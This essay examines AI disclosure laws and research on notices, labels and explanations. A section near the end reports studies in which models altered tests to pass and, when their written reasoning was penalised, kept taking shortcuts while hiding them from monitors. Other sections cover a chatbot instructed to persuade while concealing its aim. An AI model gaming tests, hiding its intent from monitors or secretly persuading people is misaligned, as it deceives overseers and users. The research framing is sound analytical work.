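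Some of the examples set a low standard. A company could satisfy the draft by saying that it refused someone because of "health condition information", which hardly tells the person what to dispute. People could learn more by asking for their data. The law firm Seyfarth notes that the draft would let them obtain the data used in a decision, including scores and inferences, in a form that helps them decide whether to seek a correction or a review.

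Crenshaw wanted companies to disclose only the categories of data behind a score, not the score itself, because people could use scores to reconstruct a model. The risk is real for a formula as simple as the one Petra's lender uses, but much smaller for a model that has hundreds of variables and gives each person one score. Under his proposal, Louis could have received less information than she got from SafeRent's report. EPIC and two other advocacy groups pressed for stronger rules at the same stage.

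### Would correction or review have helped?

Colorado's act gives people a right to correct data, but not to correct a score. That right would help Petra, but Louis could not have used it to challenge her score of 324.

Human review could have helped Louis more. Under the act, the reviewer must have authority to override the decision, consider the available relevant evidence, and not default to the system's output. A reviewer would have had to consider evidence like her landlord references. Under a law like Colorado's, the management company could not simply have answered that it did not accept appeals.

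The act requires review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which might let a lender refuse a review that would cost more than the loan would earn. People close to the cut-off, like Petra, would then lose the right to a review, although they are among the most likely to have been refused by mistake. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* reports that the August draft reversed the presumption for severe and irreversible denials of basic human needs. The draft also gave companies 45 days to complete a review and told them to suspend the adverse outcome during that time when possible. A tenant could easily lose an apartment in 45 days if the landlord did not hold it for her.

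California's opt-out comes earlier, so someone who expects a system to misjudge her can avoid it altogether. But she has to choose before she knows the result, and the alternative might be slower or no fairer. Colorado's general privacy law also lets people opt out of some automated profiling, but its scope differs from the new act's. FPF (2026), a privacy think tank, warned that someone whose case falls under only one of two such laws could go without an explanation, an opt-out or an appeal.

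### Which rules come with a power to act?

European data protection law adds the most protections to the explanation it requires. When software alone makes a decision about someone because a contract requires it or the person consented, Article 22 entitles them to have a human intervene, to give their point of view and to contest the result. If a specific law authorises the decision instead, that law must contain safeguards. Regulators can demand all the information they need, and courts can inspect alleged trade secrets. Enforcement was the weak point in CK's case, because the city that should have carried out the judgment did not.

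Colorado links disclosure to correction and to review by someone who can change the decision, including for many decisions in which a human took part. But people cannot sue under the act if a company ignores their request. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and must usually first give the company 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed. Legislators gave the state's law department $46,190 to implement the act in the 2026–27 budget year, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. According to Crenshaw, the attorney general's office has said that it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust, so a refusal to review one tenant's application is unlikely to be a priority.

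The act leaves existing discrimination law in place. It also voids contract terms that would make a software developer or its customer take on liability for the other's discrimination, except in some cases where the customer used the software in a way the developer had not intended. A tenant in Louis's position could use the disclosure to find out which company to sue. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many enforcement actions the office brought and how many chances it gave companies to fix violations. The report doesn't have to include how many people corrected their data, got a review or had a decision reversed, so readers may learn little from it about whether these rights work.

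California gives people either a way to opt out of the automated system or an appeal to someone who can overturn its decision, but only when no human was properly involved in making that decision. The state's privacy agency and attorney general enforce the rules.

A US credit notice does not oblige the lender to reconsider its decision. An applicant can sue a lender that fails to give proper reasons, and the reasons may help her prove discrimination, which the same act forbids. If the reasons are accurate and lawful, she can only apply again or try another lender. Article 86 of the AI Act likewise provides a right to an explanation but not to a review of the decision, so a person who finds a mistake has to rely on another law to have the decision reviewed.

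## When is disclosed information ignored or too much to use?

All these rights depend on people noticing what an organisation sends or shows them. From January 2027, someone who applies for twenty apartments in Colorado could see twenty notices about automated systems. She has little reason to read any of them until a landlord turns her down.

### Too much in one notice, and too many notices

American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think that compulsory notices hardly ever help the people who receive them. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, a summary of their book of the same name, Ben-Shahar (2014) begins by suggesting that American lawmakers may use mandated disclosure more often than any other regulatory method, and with the least success.

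Disclosure laws make specialists give facts to people who know less, so that those people can choose well. Ben-Shahar and Schneider object that people who lack this knowledge are therefore badly placed to use complicated facts, and often don't want to. The law professor Bubb reviews their book in *TMI?* and retells its story of someone who tries to read every disclosure they encounter in a single day. The person pauses the morning news to read the small print in a commercial, studies the toaster's warning label before breakfast, and faces a long licence agreement with a software update at work.

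The book distinguishes overload, where one disclosure contains too much for its reader to use, from accumulation, where a person receives too many disclosures to attend to, even if each is short.

In The Regulatory Review's *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider use mortgages to show how laboratory tests of disclosure differ from real use. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau redesigned its mortgage disclosures, and the new forms did well in laboratory tests. But a borrower signing a real mortgage receives at least 50 forms, often totaling more than 100 pages, and the bureau's is only one of them.

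Suppose she is willing to spend half an hour on all 50 forms, or 36 seconds on each. If the bureau halves the length of its form, she may understand that one better, but the other 49 will be as long as before. If every agency cut its form to a single page, she would still have 50 pages to read about insurance, tax, privacy and fraud, and would not know which mattered. No agency has the authority to remove the others' forms. Ben-Shahar and Schneider compare lawmakers to farmers who graze their animals on common land, because each new notice uses up some of the public's attention and lawmakers never take that into account. Shorter notices might even encourage lawmakers to require more of them.

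The build-up of disclosures is probably a bigger problem for notices that people see before a decision than for explanations they get after a refusal. Mary Louis, for example, answered her refusal email and offered references, so inattention does not explain why she failed.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider want lawmakers to abandon mandated disclosure rather than improve it. They expect intermediaries to give people better advice, and claim that intermediaries can do this without disclosure laws. That seems wrong for at least some intermediaries. The community groups that negotiated with American banks over lending in neglected areas used data that the banks published only because a law required it.

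### Test it, or regulate instead

Bubb accepts much of the book's criticism but not its conclusion. The book mainly attacks disclosure that tries to help people deliberate. Disclosure can also steer people's behaviour through their quick, intuitive reactions, without teaching them much. A restaurant's letter grade, for example, can put off a diner who knows nothing about the inspector's checklist. Bubb objects to this kind of disclosure too, but not mainly because of overload. He thinks a general presumption against disclosure is as careless as general enthusiasm for it, and that researchers should test which disclosures work.

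In The Regulatory Review's *Mistaking the Symptom for the Disease*, Lauren Willis, another law professor, agrees that disclosure has failed but blames the absence of other regulation. She discusses Ms. Castellana, a car buyer from the book who drove her new car home before the seller had found a lender for her loan. In such a sale, the seller can later demand that the buyer accept a more expensive loan, or cancel the deal. Ben-Shahar and Schneider blame her trouble partly on a disclosure she could not understand. Willis answers that the law should not allow this kind of sale, however clearly the seller describes it.

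She also points out that a company making thousands of sales can justify the effort of writing pages of terms, but a customer who makes many small purchases doesn't have time to study them all. A clearer notice does not remove that imbalance. Willis has proposed instead requiring companies to show that their customers understand a product's key features, or at least use it suitably.

Willis and the book disagree mainly about whether competition protects people who ignore the small print. It often can't protect people subject to automated decisions, because someone else chooses the system. Landlords, for example, choose the company that screens their tenants. Willis's diagnosis therefore fits Louis's case better, since even a perfectly clear notice would not have changed the 443-point threshold.

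### Who reads a privacy policy?

The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019) describes a study by Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen that tracked the browsing of more than 90,000 American households. Only one or two of every 1,000 people shopping for software opened the licence agreement.

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020), in *The biggest lie on the Internet*, invited 543 people to join NameDrop, a social network that did not exist. When they signed up, 74% chose a "quick join" option that skipped the privacy policy. Everyone then saw the terms of service and spent an average of 51 seconds on them, enough time to read about 210 words at 250 words a minute. The terms let NameDrop share users' data with their employers and the National Security Agency, and required a first-born child as payment. Some 93% of participants agreed to the terms, and 98% missed these clauses.

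The participants were undergraduates from one large class, and according to PCWorld, the researchers told them that their university was working with NameDrop. They could reasonably have assumed that someone at the university had checked it. But students are not unusually careless. Public Citizen's *Study finds 83% of consumers agreed to social network terms of service* reports a similar experiment by the same researchers with 500 people aged 50 and over, most of whom accepted terms under which they could lose a kidney.

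If length were the main obstacle, shorter policies should help. In *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016) tested the techniques that lawmakers and consumer groups recommend for making privacy notices clearer, along with warning boxes that listed only the terms people would least expect. They measured what participants understood and whether they still gave away personal information. Ben-Shahar had already argued in print that disclosure fails, so he and Chilton circulated a draft before collecting data to head off suspicion that they had found what they wanted.

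None of the techniques informed people better or changed what they did, which counts against trying to fix notices by simplifying them. A year later, at a hearing on algorithms, Ben-Shahar (2017) cited his research when he advised Congress to look for remedies other than disclosure and transparency. But the experiment concerned privacy terms, which people meet while they are trying to do something else. Someone whose loan application was just rejected has a stronger reason to read a short explanation, and the experiment did not test that situation.

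### When a model's workings distract people

People who do read a disclosure can end up worse off for it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked 3,800 people to estimate New York apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone who used the model saw the same details of each apartment and the same predicted price. Some also saw the formula behind the prediction, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Only the presentation varied, so it had to be the cause of any difference in people's answers.

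The first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula did not account for how unusual this combination was, so it valued the apartment at $700,000 more than an otherwise identical one with a single bathroom. Participants who could see the formula had the information they needed to notice the mistake, but their estimates stayed closer to the inflated price than those of people who saw only the prediction. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten, produced the same result.

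People who saw a simple formula with only two factors were better at guessing what the model would predict. But they did not follow its predictions for ordinary apartments any more closely, even though doing so would have made their estimates more accurate.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula may have overloaded people, leaving them less attention for the apartment. In a third experiment, 1,000 participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula were no worse than the others at correcting the error. In a fourth experiment, about half of the 800 participants received a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The formula again made people worse at correcting the error when they had no warning, but the difference essentially disappeared among those who received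 one.

The harm in the first two experiments could also have come from asking participants to guess the model's prediction before giving their own estimate. Those with the formula guessed well, so they started from a figure that was too high. The fourth experiment left out this step and the formula still did harm, so overload is the more convincing explanation.

The participants were members of the public working with one simple model, and professionals who used it every day might do better. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had time to study the formula and used it to design the three-bathroom apartment. They could see from the large amount it added per bathroom where the model would fail. The formula distracted participants, who were pricing one apartment after another.

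Laws such as Colorado's rely on human reviewers, and a reviewer with a stack of rejected applications is in much the same position as the participants. An alert that an applicant is unusual may help the reviewer more than the model's formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggested asking people for their own estimate first, and hiding a model's workings until someone asks to see them.

More recent work on news articles offers some support for that last idea, although it measured trust, not accuracy. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared a one-line notice that AI had helped write an article with a detailed account of how it had helped. Only the detailed account lowered readers' trust, but in their comments readers preferred either that account or a short notice with more detail on demand.

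### "Made by AI"

A label saying that AI made something is about as short as a disclosure can be, so it should not overload people. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* sets out the European duties to disclose AI content. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes SB 1000, which amended California's law on disclosing AI content, the AI Transparency Act.

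| Duty | Place | Who can perceive the disclosure | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious | EU | The user | 2 August 2026 |
| Label deepfakes, meaning realistic fake images, audio or video | EU | Anyone who sees or hears them | 2 August 2026 |
| Label AI text on matters of public interest, unless a person reviewed it and takes responsibility | EU | Readers | 2 August 2026 |
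| Put machine-readable marks in generated text, images, audio and video | EU | People with detection software | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for systems already on the market |
| Put hidden marks in generated images, audio and video, and offer a free tool to check them | California | Anyone who uses the tool | 2 August 2026, with changes from 30 September |

European rules address the problem of ignored notices. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), under the Commission's guidelines companies cannot rely on notices buried in terms and conditions or general banners saying that a website's services use AI. They must inform people at the point where they encounter the system. Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover.

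The European Commission expects the transparency obligations to reduce "the risk of deception and manipulation" (*Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers*, 2026). A week before the obligations took effect, two political communication researchers tested whether a label protects people from a manipulative chatbot.

### Does the label make a chatbot less persuasive?

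Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Its instructions were to persuade people with facts and evidence and to conceal this aim. One group saw no disclosure. A second saw the EU's "AI-generated" label before the conversation and a banner throughout it. A third saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the one to conceal its aim. The researchers did not tell the chatbot which group each person was in, so it could not adjust its arguments.

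| What people saw | Average rise in support for the policy, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The label made practically no difference, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. People noticed the label, since 97.8% of those who saw it remembered it afterwards. But they did not need it to know that they had been talking to an AI, since at least 98% of every group knew this, including the group without a label.

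Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite two studies of whether knowing that AI is involved makes people harder to persuade. In an experiment by Boissin and colleagues, a conversation was about equally persuasive whether people thought their partner was human or an AI. Gallegos and colleagues found that labelling written political messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. These findings count against the objection that the test above is unfair because Article 50 does not require a notice when the use of AI is obvious, and a label could matter more to someone who believes she is talking to a person.

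Disclosing the chatbot's instructions worked much better than the plain label. Unlike the label, it also made people more critical of the campaign behind the chatbot and more willing to see the campaign punished. Accountability depends on this kind of reaction, because it is directed at someone who can answer for the system. But the disclosure did not fully protect people. They had read that the chatbot would try to persuade them and would hide it, and their views still moved about half as much as everyone else's.

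Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cannot tell which part of the disclosure worked, because everyone in the third group saw the aim, the method and the order to conceal them together. They also chose topics on which chatbots had already proved persuasive, and the effect could wear off after people have seen many such warnings. A real campaign would have to describe its purpose honestly, so the researchers recommend making such statements binding and open to audit.

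European law requires political advertisements to name their sponsor and, if personal data was used to target them, to explain how their audience was chosen, but it does not require the same of chatbots. Article 50 of the AI Act makes organisations tell people when a system is reading their emotions, but the Commission's guidance does not require them to disclose what the system is for. The rules are stricter in one respect for AI agents, which carry out tasks on someone's behalf. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), companies must design agents to disclose whom they are acting for, so people at least know whom to complain to.

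### What happens to unlabelled material?

Labels may have more effect in a social media feed, where people often can't tell who made a post. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr do not claim that their result covers feeds. Labels can affect what people believe. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested a label on an article with a representative sample of British adults and found that readers thought the labelled version less accurate, although the label had limited effects beyond that.

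How an image was made is a poor guide to whether the claim beside it is true. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which labels on AI-generated images made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with those images, as intended. The labels also made people doubt true claims illustrated with labelled images, and made them more willing to believe false claims illustrated with human-made ones. Participants seem to have used the presence or absence of a label to judge whether the claim was true.

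Researchers had already found that when only some posts carry a warning that they are disputed, people find the others more credible. They called this the implied truth effect. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. So teaching the public what the EU's label means may not remove the effect.

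Much AI material will be unlabelled because of the exceptions to Article 50. People who make deepfakes for personal reasons and post them on social media don't have to label them, and neither does anyone whose deepfake dates from before August 2026. A newspaper can publish AI-written text without a label if an editor has properly checked it. Each exception is defensible; few people, for example, would want the state to police private jokes. But together they mean that people can't safely infer anything from a missing label, though the experiments suggest that many will.

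Labels warning of a danger instead of describing a post's origin might avoid some of this. *Unspectacular Feed* reports that labels describing how a post was made had little effect on whether people intended to share or engage with it, while labels warning that it could mislead were better at discouraging them from spreading misinformation. But somebody has to judge which posts are misleading, which is much harder and more contentious than detecting AI.

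### Does honesty cost people trust?

Many labels depend on people admitting that they used AI, and those who do are often judged more harshly. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann with more than 3,000 participants. People who disclosed using AI were trusted less, apparently because others saw their work as less legitimate. This happened whether or not the audience already suspected that they had used AI. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes a study by Rae in which readers trusted a text's quality as much as before but thought its creator less qualified and less hard-working.

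The penalty is not universal. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) reports that advertising experiments have found effects in both directions. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) reports that when Akpinar and colleagues showed people research abstracts without a disclosure, the readers speculated about whether AI had written them. A disclosure settled the question and increased their trust in the abstracts. They found abstracts written by a person and edited by AI the clearest. An honest disclosure of modest AI use may reassure readers in a field where people already suspect it.

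Where the penalty does exist, it gives people a reason to keep quiet or stay vague. Participants in *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026), a study of how people disclose AI use in research, often described disclosure as an honour system, because nobody checks it. One said they would "keep it high level". When labels aren't verified, people who hide their AI use avoid the penalty that honest users face, unless someone catches them.

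### Marks that only software can read

Hidden marks avoid some of these problems because the system adds them automatically and they don't take up the public's attention. California's original act also required companies to offer users a visible label they could add to their content. SB 1000 dropped that requirement but kept the hidden mark, which must be very hard to remove, and extended the law to generative AI systems with fewer than a million users.

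Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, complains that a person who receives a marked image from a friend learns nothing from the mark. This is fair, although anyone suspicious enough to use California's free tool can find out. The state also passed a law in 2025 to make large platforms detect such marks and show users the information in them (CalMatters, *AB 853*, 2025). That would reach more people but also bring back the visible label and, presumably, false confidence in content without one.

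The marks are likely to be most useful to journalists, researchers and platforms that check many images. Someone who finds a fake video of herself could learn which company's system produced it and when. The amended act generally bars the tool from revealing personal information, so she would not learn who made the video, and it could stay online even if it was properly marked. If the company failed to add the mark, the state could seek $5,000 for each day of the violation, according to a California Legislature analysis.

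## When does disclosure mislead people?

A notice can leave people worse off if they believe it and wrongly conclude that a decision was sound or that a system deserves their trust, whereas a notice nobody reads has little effect. Even a true notice can mislead people this way, because it may contain nothing useful or omit the one fact that would have changed their minds.

### Explanations with nothing in them

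In 1978 the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues had a researcher ask people at a library photocopier for permission to copy five pages first. When the researcher gave no reason, 60% agreed, compared with 94% when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. A third group heard that the researcher needed the machine "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a photocopier, and 93% of them agreed. Psychologists call such an empty reason placebic. When the favour was larger, with 20 pages to copy, only a real reason made people more likely to agree.

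In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested the same idea on software. They asked 30 people to plan meals for an imaginary mother with a nutrition app. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw placebic ones, such as a statement that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The app recommended a salad for lunch, although the mother disliked salad. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four of the ten people in each of the other groups did. People also gave the app similar trust ratings whether its explanations were real or placebic.

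With ten people in a group, this is only weak evidence. The placebic text also told people that they would get the best result by following the recommendation, since the algorithm had calculated it. That reason explains nothing, but the promise of the best result could still have influenced people. All four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother.

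In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) ran a larger study with 189 Americans, who had to work out when imaginary people should start drawing Social Security, the US state pension. Someone who starts later gets larger payments for fewer years, so the best age depends partly on how long the person will live. Participants practised on ten cases, saw the right answer after each one, and then took a test without help.

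During practice, a third of them also received "actionable" explanations, for example that a person with a long life ahead should file later to get larger payments. Another third received "placebic" explanations, for example that filing at 70 would bring this person the most money in the long run. The rest received no explanation.

On the test, people who had seen actionable explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years for people who had seen placebic explanations and 2.87 for people who had seen none. Of these differences, only the one between the actionable and placebic groups was statistically significant, though the actionable group also earned significantly larger accuracy bonuses than either of the others. Yet the actionable and placebic groups were equally satisfied with the AI agent, even though only the actionable explanations had taught people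 something.

Shymanski and colleagues expected people given empty ("placebic") explanations to be more satisfied than people given none, but the placebic group was not more satisfied.

Other researchers have found no placebo effect, or the reverse of one. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) had people identify offensive tweets with the help of software that highlighted a few words in each tweet, either the words that had influenced it or random ones. In the 286 valid responses, neither kind of highlighting raised reported trust, and random highlighting lowered it when the software was right 76% of the time. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little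 sense to them. In *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?*, Epstein, Foppiani and colleagues (2021) told some of their 1,473 American participants how a system had produced its warning labels, and those people trusted the labels no more than the others did.

I suspect much depends on whether people can see that an explanation is bad. The flaw is easier to see when an explanation highlights the word "the" than when it repeats the answer in a smooth sentence. But even fluent nonsense has mixed effects. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, showed people AI predictions about old Eurovision songs, some with plausible explanations unrelated to how the AI made them. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave these bogus explanations, yet participants reported trusting it more. The finding about trust is shaky because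 only 31 of the 80 participants answered those questions.

On average, explanations of any kind seem to be only weakly related to trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20, so differences in explainability account for roughly 4% of the variation in trust. Empty explanations may therefore reassure customers less than a company hopes. The larger worry is that customers may not complain when they receive them.

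### When more detail lowers trust

In *How Much Information?* (2016), Kizilcec tested whether a fuller explanation reassures people more than a partial one. The 103 participants were taking an online course in which students graded one another's essays, and the course software adjusted these grades to correct for harsh or careless graders.

Kizilcec randomly assigned the students to three levels of detail. Some saw one sentence giving their grade. Others also read that the software had adjusted the grade for their graders' bias and accuracy, and saw a short description of the statistical method. The rest saw all of this plus the original grades from their peers and how the software had changed them. Students then rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers. The table gives their average ratings on a scale from 0 to 6.

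| Student's grade | Grade only | Grade and method | Grade, method and original grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower than expected | 3.02 | 3.72 | 2.77 |
| About as expected | 4.18 | 3.70 | 3.89 |

Overall, the amount of detail made no difference to trust. It mattered only to students who got a lower grade than they had given themselves. A description of the method raised their trust to the level of everyone else's, but seeing the original grades lowered it again. The groups were small and came from a single course.

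Kizilcec concluded that designers should aim for a middle amount of transparency, "not too little and not too much". That is good advice for getting students to trust the system, but more doubtful for getting the grades right. The original grades were the only information a student could have used to dispute a particular result, and the disappointed students who received them trusted the system least. Some of them may have had good reason. A company that chose its level of detail by measuring trust would explain its method but withhold the information people need to dispute their results.

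### Leaving out the part that matters

An explanation can also be informative and still mislead people. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, asked 41 law students whether they would trust a model enough to use it in bail decisions. The model used race and gender to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime if released.

Among students who saw the model itself, 9.1% said they would trust it. The others each saw one of three simplified explanations of it. Of those whose explanation mentioned race and gender, 10% said they would trust the model, compared with 70% and 88% in the two groups whose explanations left them out.

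Each group had only about ten students, but the difference is too large to put down to chance. The reasons the students gave show that they were mostly looking for race and gender, as a lawyer should. Because the explanation didn't mention either, they concluded that the model didn't use them, even though the researchers had warned them that the explanations described correlations, not causes.

Facebook has done something similar on a much larger scale, though not necessarily intending to mislead. Users can click on an advertisement and ask "Why am I seeing this?" In *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018), Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues audited the answers. They bought advertisements targeted at volunteers, so they could compare the true targeting with what Facebook told the volunteers.

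Researchers found that Facebook's notices explaining why a user saw an ad were often incomplete and sometimes misleading. Apart from basic facts such as age and location, a notice gave at most one of the characteristics the advertiser had chosen, and Facebook tended to pick the most common one. If an advertiser targeted people interested in both music and a particular illness, the notice would probably mention only music. An advertiser could therefore hide a sensitive choice by adding a popular one.

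Facebook expanded the notices in 2019 so that they could list more of the interests and categories behind an advertisement. But another audit that year showed that the advertiser's choices only partly determine who sees an advertisement. In *Discrimination through Optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) ran job advertisements with identical targeting and let Facebook's software select which eligible people saw each one. Advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male, while those for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female. A complete and accurate list of the advertiser's choices would have been the same for both.

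In 2023 Meta, Facebook's parent company, added information about how its machine learning models use people's activity to choose advertisements. The EU's Digital Services Act also requires platforms to tell users the main parameters used to select them for an advertisement. These changes address the right gap. Still, no single user could have seen the pattern in the lumber advertisements from her own notice, however good it was, just as no single tenant could see a racial disparity in tenant scores.

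### Advisers who admit a conflict of interest

Besides changing people's beliefs about a system that stays the same, disclosure can change how the discloser behaves, sometimes for the worse.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had students guess how much money was in jars of coins. The guessers saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned more for accurate guesses. Each had an adviser who could look at the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate. Others earned more when the guess was high, and the experimenters told some guessers about this conflict of interest.

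Advisers who benefited from accuracy suggested about $16 on average, compared with about $20 from advisers with a hidden conflict and about $24 from those with a disclosed one. Guessers who knew about the conflict were more sceptical, and went about $6 below the advice instead of about $3. But the advice had risen by $4, so their guesses were still higher than those of guessers who weren't told about it. They also earned less, and their advisers earned more.

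Two explanations seem plausible. An adviser who expects people to discount her advice may exaggerate to make up for it. She may also feel that she no longer owes people honest advice once she has warned them. The same three researchers found support for both explanations in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), and also found that people were better at discounting biased advice when they could see it next to unbiased advice.

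Disclosure does not always cause this harm. In a later experiment, *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps* (2013), Ismayilov and Potters found that disclosure had neither effect. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers decide whether to accept a conflict of interest. Advisers who would have had to disclose the conflict tended to turn it down, and so gave less biased advice. In *Conflict of Interest Disclosure as a Reminder of Professional Norms* (2019), Sah found that disclosure could also reduce bias where advisers are expected to put their clients first.

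The original result therefore seems to describe what happens when advisers cannot avoid a conflict of interest and have no professional duty to resist it, rather than the effect of disclosure in general. The experiments also involved students and coins, not automated systems. But the distinction is still useful. Suppose a law required companies to disclose that their shopping chatbots earn commission on some products. A company could give up the commission, or it could publish the notice and have the chatbot push those products harder. Lawmakers who expect the first response should check that companies have a reason to prefer it.

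### When a model writes down its own reasoning

Many recent AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. This seems like an ideal form of disclosure because it comes from the system itself and is in plain language. Developers read it to check whether a model is getting a good score without properly doing the task, for instance by altering the tests a program has to pass instead of fixing the program.

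In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which it had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The model then openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the training had worked very well. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had earlier applied such a penalty on purpose in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), and their model learned to hide its intent and kept taking shortcuts.

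Here, as with the advisers, watching a disclosure changed what went into it. Training makes whatever it rewards more common, and a model could avoid the penalty either by not taking a shortcut or by taking one and not writing about it, so it need not have intended to hide anything. The same could happen if a company trained a model to produce reasoning that customers liked.

The written reasoning can also mislead people when nobody has penalised it. Researchers have found that it does not always accurately reflect how a model reached its answer, and companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally show users a summary instead of the original. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates AI answers to hard science and mathematics questions that they probably couldn't solve themselves. Half of the answers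 were wrong. The participants were in five groups of 25 and earned a bonus for judging the answers correctly. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

| What people saw | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
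| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are right. People who read the full reasoning accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and hardly any more wrong ones. The researchers measured false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and this share was highest among people who saw only the answer. The argument written to defend the answer comes closest to being misleading, but with about 100 wrong answers in each group, a gap of five percentage points could easily be chance.

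The table shows that none of this helped much. Even when people could see the full reasoning, they accepted more than half of the wrong answers. A customer who reads a page of sensible-looking steps may feel that she has checked the result, even though she has only confirmed that the steps read well.

### What would catch a misleading disclosure?

Asking people whether they were satisfied with an explanation is the easiest check, but it would have missed nearly every problem described here. Shymanski and colleagues' participants liked the agent equally whether or not it taught them anything, and their ratings of its explanations depended on how well they had done in the test. *The Illusion of Control* (2018) reports that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had control settings, whether or not the settings worked. If surveyed, the law students would presumably have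 given the highest ratings to the explanations that left out race and gender.

How much people say they trust software can also differ from how much they rely on it. In one part of the experiment with offensive tweets, the software was right 97% of the time. People who saw its real reasons reported less trust than people who saw no reasons, but they were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. Each person saw only about one mistake, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

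A company also cannot rely on readers to report faults. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer inside an AI explanation, and 87% of participants missed it. They had little reason to read closely, because the case was easy and the AI agreed with them, but most explanations reach people under the same conditions. In 44.8% of all cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation.

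Explanations that are rated as well written may still fail to help people, and may even mislead them. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) took energy-forecast explanations that had scored highly for clarity and plausibility, and had language models use them in five tasks. The explanations did not improve accuracy in any task, and they made the models worse at noticing when a forecast was unreliable. Human readers might do better, but we can't assume they would.

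To detect an empty explanation, a company has to test whether people can use it for a task. Eiband and colleagues suggest comparing real explanations both with no explanation and with placebic ones, which contain no useful information, because any benefit might come simply from seeing some text. A lender could go further by planting errors in volunteers' records, refusing them all, and sending half of them its usual letter and the other half an empty one. If both groups found equally few errors, the usual letter would be useless for contesting a decision.

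That test would not catch a selective explanation, which can be useful for some purposes. Neither would checking whether the explanation matches the model's predictions, because all three explanations of the bail model did so at least 97% of the time. Letting people ask their own questions worked better. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave six other law students a tool for exploring the model, including how it treated different races and genders, and only one of them trusted the model. A sample of six is weak evidence, but the audits of Facebook support the same conclusion. The auditors learned the truth by running their own advertisements, not by reading the notices more carefully. To catch a selective explanation, someone other than the discloser has to choose what to test.

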